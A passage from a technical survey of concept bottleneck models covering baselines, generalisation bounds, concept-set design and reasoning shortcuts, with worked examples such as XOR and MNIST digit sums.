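On CIFAR-100, the gap between random concepts and VLG-CBM is 36 points, whereas the two nearly tie under a looser head. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at five concepts per class is a good measure of how meaningful a concept layer is. The last row is evidence against this. There the frozen network had already learned the bird species, and random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points and came within 8 points of the full network's 76.7%. When features already separate the classes, each random mixture of them probably keeps so much class information that five mixtures are nearly enough to classify well.

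Reports of a CBM's task accuracy should therefore include a random baseline with the same frozen network, number of concepts and sparsity. For models that turn concept names into scores through a text encoder, irrelevant words are a closer control. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes such words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and adds strings of random letters. With SAIL, one of the vision-language models tested, both relevant and irrelevant concepts produced high scores on ordinary photographs.

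Replacing the trained head with an oracle head is more informative than either baseline, and it lets us use the basic inequality in reverse, to bound concept error from below using task error. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes whose true concepts are known. They fitted the concepts on abstract patterns that look nothing like the test images. A head trained on the resulting scores classified 100% of test images correctly. Given the same scores, an oracle head, which applies the correct rule from concepts to classes, classified only 21% correctly. The oracle head makes no mistakes on true concepts, so its oracle risk is zero and all of its error must come from concept mistakes. If it takes rounded concepts, at least 79% of the images had at least one concept wrong, although the average accuracy per concept was 77%.

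## What bounds from a finite training set guarantee

The inequalities so far concern risk over the whole data distribution. A CBM is trained on a finite sample, so its builder needs to know how fast the error falls as the sample grows and whether annotating concepts makes it fall faster. In a simple linear model, concept labels can cut the error caused by limited data to a tenth. But most results of this kind bound only the label error. Those that also bound concept error measure it on inputs from the training distribution, so they concern accuracy and don't establish that the model learned the intended concepts unless strong extra assumptions hold.

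### When concept labels save training examples

Koh and colleagues work out the case in which everything is linear. The input $x$ is a row of $d$ independent normal variables, and it generates $k$ concepts and a numerical label:

$$c=xB+\varepsilon_1,\qquad y=cb+\varepsilon_2.$$

The noise has variance $\sigma_C^2$ in each concept and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the label. The columns of $B$ are orthonormal and $b$ has length 1. The independent bottleneck estimates $B$ by least squares from $n$ pairs $(x,c)$, estimates $b$ from $n$ other pairs $(c,y)$, and predicts $x\hat B\hat b$. A direct model regresses $y$ on $x$ using $n$ pairs. Even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of $\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2$, and the excess error is whatever a fitted model adds to that. Their Proposition 1 states that, as $n$ grows,

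$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the direct model}}\;\le\;\frac{\frac kd\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}.$$

The formula follows from the rule that, with many examples, least squares adds an error of about the noise variance times the number of fitted coefficients, divided by $n$. The direct model fits $d$ coefficients against both concept and label noise, so its excess error is about $d(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)/n$. In the bottleneck, label noise affects only the $k$ coefficients of the head and adds at most $k\sigma_Y^2/n$, while concept noise still adds $d\sigma_C^2/n$. The bottleneck therefore helps most when there are far fewer concepts than inputs and the concepts are much less noisy than the label.

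With 1,000 input features, 10 concepts, a label noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the direct model's is at most $(0.01+0.1)/1.1=0.10$. With $n=10{,}000$ training examples, the excess error is about 0.12 for the direct model and 0.012 for the bottleneck. Adding the unavoidable error of 1.1 gives total errors of about 1.22 and 1.11. If the concepts were as noisy as the label, the ratio would be about one half.

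The comparison favours the bottleneck in two ways. It uses $n$ examples for each of its two regressions, $2n$ in total, and 200,000 concept annotations that the direct model does not use. If it split $n$ examples equally between the regressions, the bound on the ratio would double to 0.20.

The concepts are also complete by construction, because the input affects the label only through them. This is why the ratio can never exceed 1. If the concepts missed a part of the input that accounts for 0.05 of the label's variance, the bottleneck would keep that error at any sample size, and the direct model would overtake it at about 20,000 examples.

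The experiments are loosely consistent with Proposition 1. On the knee data, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird data, where the concepts are 112 crowdsourced attributes, the ordinary network and the joint CBM were more accurate than the other two CBMs at every sample size. Because these are deep networks, Proposition 1 suggests a possible reason for the difference but doesn't prove it.

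A small label error does not show that this model learned the intended concepts, because for any rotation matrix $Q$, replacing $B$ with $BQ$ and $b$ with $Q^\top b$ leaves every prediction unchanged but makes each "concept" a mixture of the original ten. Only the concept labels in the first regression tie the columns of $\hat B$ to the named concepts.

### A loss that counts concept errors too

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study joint training in a linear network with $N$ inputs, $K$ concepts and $M$ outputs, where a matrix $B$ maps inputs to concepts and a matrix $A$ maps concepts to outputs. The learner is Bayesian: it starts from a prior distribution over the weights, updates it on the data, and averages its predictions over the result. Its generalisation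 error $G_n$ is the KL divergence between the true distribution of labels and concepts, given the input, and the predicted one. For large $n$,

$$\mathbb E[G_n]\approx\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

in natural-log units (nats). The constant $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and doubling it doubles the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how rare good weights are. The share of the prior's probability on weights whose KL divergence from the truth is below a small $t$ shrinks roughly like $t^\lambda$ as $t$ approaches zero. If only one setting of the weights fits perfectly, all $p$ weights must be nearly right, and $\lambda=p/2$. If many settings make identical predictions, good weights are more common and $\lambda$ is smaller.

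An ordinary linear network is of the redundant kind, because the data determine only the product $AB$. With one output and fewer hidden units than inputs, its coefficient is $N/2$, by an earlier theorem of Aoyagi and Watanabe. Concept labels remove the redundancy. They determine $B$, and the labels then determine $A$, provided that no concept is a linear combination of the others. The coefficient of a CBM is therefore half its number of weights:

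$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(M+N).$$

For 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and one output, this gives 500 for the ordinary network and 5,005 for the CBM. In the same setting, Koh and colleagues find that the bottleneck's error is about a tenth of the direct model's, while Hayashi and Sawada find that it is ten times the direct model's.

The two results are compatible because they measure different errors. Koh and colleagues measure squared error on the label alone. Hayashi and Sawada measure error on ten concepts and a label for the CBM, but only on the label for the ordinary network. Of the 5,005, the weights that predict the concepts account for 5,000 and the head for 5. KL divergence also measures each error relative to the noise, so clean concepts, the source of the gain in Proposition 1, bring no advantage here.

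A fairer comparison is with a multitask network, which predicts both the concepts and the label from a shared hidden layer. Hayashi and Sawada also give a formula for this network's coefficient. In the same example, with ten linearly independent concepts, it is 5,005 for ten hidden units and 5,010 for twenty. So when both models have to predict the concepts, the bottleneck does not raise the coefficient.

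Since $G_n$ includes the concepts, a small value limits how wrong they are on average. In the linear model, the fitted $B$ also approaches the true one as $G_n$ shrinks, and the concepts are then right on every possible input. This result assumes that no input feature is an exact linear combination of the others. If one feature measures crown colour and another wing colour, and the two always agree in the training data, the data cannot determine whether the weight for "blue crown" belongs on the first feature, the second or both. Crown, wings and species go together in bird photographs, so the theorem's assumption rules out the main problem they raise.

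Hayashi and Sawada suggest applying the theory to a linear CBM on top of a frozen network. Their version for classification with yes-or-no concepts has $\lambda=\frac12K(M+N-1)$, which is 39,816 for 512 features, $K=112$ concepts and 200 species. Dividing $\lambda$ by all 11,788 CUB photographs gives 3.4 nats, but the model has almost seven weights per photograph, so a law for very large $n$ is a poor guide here.

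### Leaving some units unnamed

In a partial CBM, some bottleneck units have concept labels and the others are free to learn whatever helps. In *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, Hayashi and Sawada (2024) prove that the coefficient of a partial CBM's Bayesian generalization error is at most the coefficient for an ordinary linear network made of the free units plus the coefficient for a CBM made of the labeled units.

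If four of the ten units in the running example are free, the bound is $500+\frac12\cdot6\cdot1001=3{,}503$, compared with 5,005 for the full CBM. The expected error is therefore lower by at least $1{,}502/n$. Most of this reduction occurs because the loss no longer counts four of the concepts. Hayashi and Sawada note that the two models observe different numbers of concepts. The theorem doesn't show that the partial CBM predicts labels better, although Hayashi and Sawada cite experiments by others in which it did.

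The free units add only 500 to the coefficient, about a quarter of 2,002, which is half the number of their weights. They add so little because the head can undo any invertible mixing of them. For the same reason, no free unit has a fixed meaning, so a lower coefficient here goes with less determined concepts.

### How many concepts to use

The results so far assume a fixed set of concepts. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) ask which concepts are worth including, and define a useful set by two properties. The first, expressiveness, means that adding the latest concept lowers the label risk when there are at least $N_0$ training examples. The second, inductive bias, means that a model using the set does better than one without a bottleneck when there are at most $N_1$ examples. They require $N_0\le N_1$, so that both properties hold for sample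 sizes from $N_0$ to $N_1$.

Both properties concern only label risk. If the background of a photograph helped to predict the label, a score for the background could satisfy them, whatever the score was called.

Their main theorem is about a linear head on a frozen embedding with $d$ features. The features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the label is an exact linear function $\omega^\top x$ of them. Each of the $k$ concepts is a direction in the embedding. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared length of the part of $\omega$ that these directions cannot express, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call misspecification. They relate the risk $R_C$ of the concept model to the risk $R_b$ of the direct one:

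$$R_C=\Big(1-\frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\Big)R_b+n\Big(\frac1d+\frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\Big)\varepsilon.$$

They conclude that a concept set should be small and still express the label well, and that misspecification matters more as the sample grows.

The formula is wrong for ordinary least squares. Its proof treats the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices as the product of their pseudoinverses, which does not hold in general. For example, with 512 features, 50 concepts that express the label perfectly, and 100 examples, the head has 50 unknown weights and 100 exact equations, so it recovers the label rule without error. But the formula gives a risk equal to 66% of the risk of always predicting zero.

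The advice survives the correction. For normally distributed features and $n>k+1$, the part of the label that the concepts miss behaves like noise with variance $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$R_C=\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{k}{n-k-1}\Big).$$

The table compares a direct model with two concept sets, on a scale where always predicting zero has a risk of 1.

| Training examples | Direct, 512 features | 50 concepts, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 200 concepts, $\varepsilon=0.02$ |
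|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 600 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The smaller set performs best when data is scarce, but the larger one overtakes it as data increases. The direct model performs best once it has as many examples as features, but only because the labels here are noise-free.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar saw the same crossover on CIFAR-10. They generated concepts with GPT-4, used CLIP to score how similar each image was to each concept's name, and trained linear heads on between 40 and 10,000 images. Sets of fewer than 100 concepts did better with few training images, and sets of more than 200 did better with many.

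A low $\varepsilon$ from few concepts is evidence that they are relevant to the label, since 50 random directions in a 512-dimensional space would leave $\varepsilon$ at about 0.90 on average. But a low $\varepsilon$ is not evidence that the concepts match their names, because any other 50 directions that span the same subspace have the same $\varepsilon$.

Noise in the concept scores also distorts the weights in the head. If a score equals the true concept plus independent noise of the same variance, least squares halves its weight in the simplest case, and correlated concepts pick up part of the lost weight. A concept may therefore have a small weight because it is hard to detect, even if it matters a great deal for the label.

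### Robustness to misleading backgrounds

Concepts can also help when a correlation in the training data later stops holding. Suppose most dogs in a training set are outdoors and most cats are indoors. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar represent the setting as a direction $z$ in the embedding. In their second theorem, the bias from the setting in a concept-based classifier is proportional to the inner product of the concept's direction with $z$, so it disappears only if the two are orthogonal.

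They tested this on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context, with 1,700 training images of cats and dogs. After checking by hand that no concept referred to the environment, they found that the concept model was more accurate than a linear head on the full CLIP embedding, and that the gap grew as the training set became more unbalanced. The concept model was also more accurate in all 12 tests in which the animals or vehicles appeared in new contexts, usually by more than 10 percentage points.

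Koh and colleagues found a similar effect with a different kind of CBM. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The CBMs misclassified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. Their explanation is that several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds during training.

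The orthogonality condition is easy to compute, but only for confounders that someone has already identified, such as "indoors". It also represents a concept as a fixed direction, so satisfying it doesn't show that CLIP's score for "floppy ears" responds to ears.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

All the formulas above assume linear models. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to any model, including deep networks, and to any finite $n$. One fixes a probability distribution $P$ over the weights before seeing the data, and training then produces another distribution $Q$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples,

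$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on the training set. The guarantee is good if the model fits the data with weights that stay close to the prior.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use this to argue for a penalty of $\beta$ times the mutual information between input and concepts, which they propose as a remedy for leakage. Their loss combines the label and concept errors. They state that the risk of the penalised model is below the PAC-Bayes bound of the unpenalised CBM by at least

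$$\Delta=\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)\big)}}-\beta\right).$$

Here $Q$ belongs to the unpenalised model, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how much the penalty reduces the divergence from the prior. The result is useful only if $\Delta$ is positive, which requires a small $\beta$.

That condition fails in Galliamov and colleagues' own experiments. With 5,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ has to be below 0.0018 even if $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is zero, and lower still for a trained network. They tried six values of $\beta$, found that none was clearly best, and settled on 0.5. That value is too large for a dataset of any size, because the condition would require $2n\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)\big)<1$, and the left side exceeds 1.38 even for a single example.

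The argument for smaller $\beta$ also has gaps. The theorem compares the penalised model's risk with an upper bound on the ordinary CBM's risk, which may be much lower than that bound. The proof also relies on the penalty bringing the weights closer to the prior. This is meant to follow from an inequality in which the information in the concepts is at most the information in the weights, but reducing the smaller quantity need not reduce the larger. Finally, this form of the bound requires a loss with an upper limit, and the cross-entropy loss used here has none. The theorem does not explain the accuracy gains that Galliamov and colleagues measured, though the gains may be real.

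Evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound for a particular CBM requires fitting a distribution over its weights, because ordinary training returns a single set of weights, which is infinitely far from a continuous prior in KL divergence. With 5,000 images, the distribution could be no more than about 92 nats from the prior for the square-root term to add at most 0.1.

### Capacity, and what held-out images add

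Capacity bounds use the size of the model class in place of the distance from a prior. If a class contains $|F|$ functions and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in it satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound is informative for a simple label head. Suppose that the head predicts a yes-or-no label from a lookup table over any five of 112 hard concepts. There are about 134 million ways to choose the five and $2^{32}$ possible tables for each choice, so $\ln|F|$ is about 41. If someone fits the head to the true concepts of 5,000 images, its oracle risk is at most 6.6 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence.

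The bound is useless for the extractor because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has $\ln|F|\approx2.2\times10^8$, and with 5,000 images the square root is about 149.

Annotated images kept out of training give a much better guarantee, because the extractor is a fixed function when it is tested on them, so its capacity no longer matters. With 5,000 such images and 112 concepts, every concept's true error rate is at most 2.8 points above its measured rate, with 95% confidence for all of them together. The margin is 1.7 points for the share of images on which the head's answer changes when true concepts replace predicted ones, because this share is a single quantity. These bounds require only that the held-out images be a random sample from the distribution where the model will be used, and that nobody used them to choose the model.

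Even a tight guarantee of this kind covers only the concept scores, not how the network computes them. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) examined both on CUB. They sorted the filters in one layer of each network into 16 groups and computed a grouping score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept and each concept's filters lie mostly in one group. A standard CBM and a version trained to sharpen the grouping had almost the same concept accuracy, 90.8% and 90.6%, but their grouping scores were 0.50 and 0.62. A concept embedding model was slightly more accurate, at 91.5%, but its grouping score was only 0.36.

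Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The score is also based on correlations between filters and concept labels, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't establish that the filters respond to the right part of the image.

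## Checking whether the labels determine the concepts

Builders can use held-out concept labels to check whether an extractor is accurate, but some have few or none and hope that training on task labels will produce the right concepts. This can work reliably only if the intended concepts are the only ones that fit the training data perfectly. When there are two or more concepts and both the extractor and the label head are flexible, other concepts always fit perfectly too. Some extra constraints rule out these alternatives, and for a small task, builders can check this before training by counting the solutions.

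### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose a driving model scores "pedestrian" and "red light" in a dashcam image, and a fixed rule tells the car to stop if either is present. An extractor that reports a red light whenever a pedestrian is present still leads to the correct action every time. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the problem, calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the model predicts the right labels from the wrong concepts. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a new rule, such as one that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road.

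A model of this kind is neuro-symbolic, meaning that people supply its head as a logical rule and training fits only the extractor, usually from labels alone. More images of the same combinations don't help identify the intended concepts. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the only sums in the training data are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor that maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 1 and 2 to 4 still gets every training sum right.

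*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues) analysed shortcuts for fixed heads. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to CBMs that also learn the head. In these models, the extractor and the head can both be wrong in ways that cancel out, which Bortolotti and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut.

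### Two maps that describe a CBM

In their framework the true concepts $c$ come first. They generate the image $x$, together with details such as handwriting style, and they determine the label through a rule $\beta^*$, so that $y=\beta^*(c)$. The extractor $g$ only sees the image. To describe what it has learned, average its output over all images that share the same true concepts:

$$\alpha(c)=\mathbb E\big[g(x)\mid c\big].$$

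The map $\alpha$ goes from true concepts to learned ones, or to a probability distribution over them if the extractor is uncertain or inconsistent. A second map, $\beta$, gives the head's output for each combination of hard concept values. In the ideal model, $\alpha$ is the identity and $\beta=\beta^*$.

Bortolotti and colleagues accept slightly more than the ideal. A CBM has the intended semantics if there are a reordering $P$ of the concepts and an invertible relabelling $\psi_j$ of each concept's values such that

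$$\alpha(c)=\psi(Pc)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta(v)=\beta^*\big(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(v)\big).$$

The first equation requires each unit to track exactly one true concept, but the units may be in a different order and may use 0 to mean "present". The second requires the head to undo those changes and then apply the true rule. A model that satisfies both equations gives the correct label for every combination of concepts, including those missing from the training data. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that has the best possible label likelihood but violates at least one of the equations.

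The definition allows renaming because units trained without concept labels have no names until someone matches them to annotations. If a unit already named "red light" activates when there is no red light, its name is wrong, even though the model may satisfy the definition.

The theory assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. Both assumptions can fail in practice. A branch may hide a bird's belly, and two knees with the same ten readings may have different arthritis grades. Bortolotti and colleagues say that relaxing the assumptions is difficult, and that without the second it may be impossible to deal with shortcuts.

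### Counting the solutions

A deterministic extractor assigns one learned combination to each true combination, and a deterministic head assigns one label to each combination it receives. If each concept has finitely many values, we can count the pairs. The counting theorem gives the number of deterministic joint shortcuts as

$$\#\big\{(\alpha,\beta):\beta(\alpha(c))=\beta^*(c)\text{ for every }c\text{ in the training data}\big\}-N_{\text{int}}.$$

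Here $N_{\text{int}}$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. If concept $j$ has $n_j$ values and $m_s$ concepts have exactly $s$ values, then $N_{\text{int}}=\prod_s m_s!\,\prod_j n_j!$, which counts the ways to reorder the concepts and relabel their values. When people supply the head, only $\alpha$ varies, and the theorem subtracts 1 instead of $N_{\text{int}}$.

An example small enough to work by hand has two yes-or-no concepts, and the training data contains all four combinations. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the concepts, so it is 1 when exactly one is present.

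Suppose first that the head is fixed to XOR. The combinations 00 and 11 give label 0, while 01 and 10 give label 1. For each true combination, the extractor can output either of two combinations without changing the label, so $2^4=16$ maps give every label correctly. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts. Three of the shortcuts only swap the concepts, reverse both, or do both at once. They still count as shortcuts under the theorem because the supplied rule fixes in advance what each input means.

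Now let the model learn its head. If the head gives label 1 to $m$ of its four possible inputs, the extractor has $m$ choices for each of the two true combinations with label 1, and $4-m$ choices for each of the two with label 0. There are $\binom4m$ such heads, so the number of perfect pairs is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{3}\binom4m m^2(4-m)^2=36+96+36=168.$$

Only $2!\cdot2!\cdot2!=8$ of these have the intended semantics, which leaves 160 joint shortcuts. In one of them, the first unit outputs the XOR, the second is always 0, and the head copies the first. This model predicts every label correctly, but neither unit corresponds to either concept.

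The example also shows why task labels alone cannot determine the concepts. There are $4!=24$ ways to recode the four combinations one-to-one, and a flexible head can undo any of them, but only 8 keep the two concepts separate. The same argument applies to any set of two or more concepts with at least two values each, because there are always recodings that mix the concepts. It also applies to any label rule, even one that gives every combination its own label.

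A simpler head is not necessarily safer. A linear head can represent 14 of the 16 rules on two binary inputs, all except XOR and its negation. Each of the eight intended pairs needs XOR or its negation, so a linear head excludes them all. The 136 perfect pairs that remain are all joint shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues also count solutions for MNIST-SumParity, where the input is two images of handwritten digits and the label is whether their sum is odd. They apply one extractor to each digit separately. For digits 0 to 4, they report 64 shortcuts with a fixed head and about 100,000 joint shortcuts with a learned head.

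Those figures actually fit digits 0 to 3, with every solution counted twice. With a fixed head, the extractor must either preserve the parity of all four digits or reverse it for all four. Either way, each digit can map to two digits, which gives $2\cdot2^4=32$ perfect maps. With a learned head, there are 55,320 perfect extractor-head pairs. For digits 0 to 4, the correct totals are 180 with a fixed head and about 58 million with a learned one, so the gap is larger than reported.

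The gap nevertheless overstates how much harder it is to learn the head, because most of the extra pairs differ only in how the head treats concept combinations that the extractor never outputs. When Bortolotti and colleagues count pairs that differ only in this way as one, the number of joint shortcuts falls from about 111,000 to about 127, compared with 63 for the fixed head.

### When zero deterministic shortcuts is enough

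Real extractors output probabilities, which may differ between two images of the same digit. The identifiability theorem covers such extractors. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every CBM with the best possible label likelihood has the intended semantics, provided its head satisfies a condition called extremality.

Extremality means that uncertainty about the concepts never raises the head's maximum confidence in its prediction. If the head predicts different labels for two concept combinations, its highest label probability must be lower for a mixture of them than for at least one of the pure combinations.

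The proof considers a model whose map $\alpha$ mixes two deterministic maps, say $a$ with weight 0.7 and $a'$ with weight 0.3. Suppose $a$ gives perfect labels with the head and $a'$ doesn't. Then for some combination in the training data, the two maps lead to different labels. There are two ways the mixture could arise:

- The extractor gives a hard answer for each image but follows $a'$ on 30% of the images with that combination. Those images get the wrong label.
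- The extractor is unsure about individual images and divides its probability between the two answers. By extremality, the head then gives the correct label a probability below 1.

Since the concepts determine the label without noise, a model achieves the best possible likelihood only if it assigns probability 1 to the correct label for every image. Neither kind of mixture does this, so a perfect model must be deterministic. By assumption, every perfect deterministic model has the intended semantics.

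The published proof assumes that only one map is perfect with a given head. This is false for symmetric rules such as XOR, where reversing both concepts also works, so mixtures of two intended solutions need a separate argument.

Extremality holds for heads that compute the label for every concept combination and average the results, weighted by each combination's probability, as probabilistic logic does. Bortolotti and colleagues also prove it for a linear head followed by a softmax, if the weights put nearly all the probability on one label for each combination. But that head has one input per combination of concepts, while a standard CBM head has one per concept. For the 112 bird attributes, a standard head has 112 inputs instead of $2^{112}$. It can treat a score of 0.5 as a third value of a yes-or-no concept, and the theorem does not exclude shortcuts that use this value.

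The theorem also requires a task with no deterministic shortcuts. The 24 recodings show that task labels alone cannot rule out such shortcuts when there are two or more concepts. Adding two digits meets this requirement if the same extractor reads each image separately. If it read two different digits as the same value, the head would receive the same input for two different sums. The extractor must therefore give all ten digits distinct values, and the head can only undo this relabelling. An extractor that read both images together could swap whole pairs of digits, which would reintroduce the shortcuts.

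### Tests on digits, shapes and driving scenes

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models without concept labels on four tasks:

- MNIST-Add asks for the sum of two handwritten digits and has no shortcuts of either kind when the model reads the digits separately.
- MNIST-SumParity asks only whether the sum is odd.
- Their version of Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes, shows two to four objects that differ in shape, colour, material and size. Logical rules define three classes. One class, for instance, requires a large cube and a large cylinder.
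- BDD-OIA contains real driving scenes, labelled with four actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts.

The digit tasks have 42,000 training examples each and Clevr has 6,000. In these tasks, every model processed the digits or objects separately. Before scoring the concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues matched learned values to true ones to maximise their correlation, so a harmless renaming did not lower the score.

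The table compares DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic model that is given the correct rule, with a CBM that learns its head. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The head score measures how well the learned head performs when given the true concepts. Collapse is higher when the extractor merges more of the true concept values.

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Head F1 |
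|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | Rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | – |
| MNIST-Add | CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-SumParity | Rule given | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| MNIST-SumParity | CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | Rule given | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | – |
| Clevr | CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| BDD-OIA | Rule given | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.88 | – |
| BDD-OIA | CBM | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

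Both models learned the digits on addition, where the theory allows no shortcuts. The theory allows many shortcuts on parity and Clevr, and there the models predicted the label well from poor concepts, even with the correct rule.

The parity results also suggest that the models found a shortcut, reading each digit only as even or odd. An extractor that did this would output only two of the ten digit values, each correct a fifth of the time, and its concept F1 after matching would be 0.07. Two other models, which learn the head as a truth table, scored 0.07, with label F1 of 0.94 and 0.99. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer simple solutions. Among solutions that fit the data, training seems to favour those that merge concepts.

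The driving results are weaker evidence of shortcuts. A shortcut by definition predicts the labels optimally, but label F1 here was only 0.62 to 0.69, so the poor concepts may come from a poor fit instead.

The CBM in the table was trained with a small extra term that encourages it to use all concept values. The preprint's appendix reports that without this term, a CBM on MNIST-Add still had a label F1 of 0.98, but its concept F1 dropped to 0.74 and its head F1 to 0.37. The task has no deterministic shortcuts, so either the small remaining label error allowed wrong concepts, or the head used soft scores in a way that violates the theorem's extremality assumption. A count of zero deterministic shortcuts is therefore a reason to expect good concepts, but the trained model still needs to be tested.

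### When a combination is missing from the data

In the counting theorem, a solution only has to be correct on the concept combinations that occur in training. Each missing combination removes a constraint and so adds solutions. If the XOR data lack the case where only the second concept is present, the number of perfect pairs rises from 168 to 384. Even with an extractor that identifies both concepts correctly, two heads then fit the training labels, XOR and "the first concept but not the second".

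Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with a biased version of MNIST-SumParity. Each training pair had two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. Each test pair had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit the training data by reading each digit's parity as 0 for even or 1 for odd, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives the right label for all three types of training pair, but it gives −1 on the test pairs, which is not a valid label.

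They trained a CBM with and without full concept labels, and with and without supervision of the head. Supervising the head means training it directly on true concepts and their labels, without images, so the training data can include combinations of concepts that no image shows.

| Concept labels | Head supervised | Label F1, training types | Label F1, new type | Head F1, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
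| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

All four models look equally good on familiar types of pairs. On the new type, supervising only the head did not help, because the extractor still supplied the wrong concepts. Concept labels alone raised the score to 0.40, which is too low for a yes-or-no question. From these labels, the model can learn to read digits but not what to predict for an even digit followed by an odd one. There are 25 such pairs, so even with a perfect extractor, $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) heads would fit the training data.

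With both kinds of supervision, the labels were right, but the head scored only 0.69 on true concepts (standard deviation 0.27 across runs). In some runs, it may therefore have relied on details of the extractor's output.

The same problem is much larger for bird models. With species-level concept labels, CUB contains at most 200 of the $2^{112}$ possible attribute combinations. Perfect concept accuracy determines $\alpha$ on those 200 but does not constrain it on any others, such as the combination for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

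### What each remedy removes

The XOR example allows an exact comparison of remedies. Each row of the table adds one constraint to a CBM that learns its head from all four combinations.

| Constraint | Perfect pairs | Joint shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 160 |
| A second task, whose label is 1 if both concepts are present | 120 | 112 |
| Each unit is 1 for half of the images | 40 | 32 |
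| Different combinations stay different | 24 | 16 |
| The head is XOR | 16 | 12 |
| Labels for the first concept | 4 | 2 |
| Each unit sees only its own object, through a shared extractor | 2 | 0 |
| Labels for both concepts | 1 | 0 |

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. If both concepts are labelled, only the ideal model remains possible. If only the first is labelled, the second unit has four possible outputs: the second concept, its reverse, the XOR, or the reverse of the XOR. In the last two cases, the head can compute the answer from the second unit alone, without using the labelled concept. High accuracy on one concept is therefore no evidence that the other unit has learned the intended concept.

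In the MNIST-SumParity tests, concept labels improved the concepts and the head and reduced collapse. But a few labels were not enough. On the biased version, a CBM with labels for two of the ten digits still had a concept F1 of 0.07.

Supervising the head fixes $\beta$ but leaves $\alpha$ free, so it reduces joint shortcuts to ordinary ones. This did little to improve the learned concepts on MNIST-SumParity and Clevr, as expected, because both tasks have many shortcuts even when the rule is known.

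Training on several tasks that share the same concepts rules out any extractor that merges two concept combinations whose labels differ on at least one task. Even if the tasks together give every combination its own label, all 24 one-to-one recodings remain possible when the model learns its heads. Extra tasks rule out more when the heads are fixed, so the second task in the table would cut the 16 perfect maps to 4. The difficulty is finding enough different tasks that use the same concepts.

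Separate processing stops the extractor from mixing information between objects. It solves the XOR case and makes addition free of shortcuts, but for parity with more than two digits, the extractor can still merge all the even digits into one group and all the odd digits into another. It also can't be used when the concepts are properties of the same object, such as a bird's crown and wing colours, unless the model can first isolate each part.

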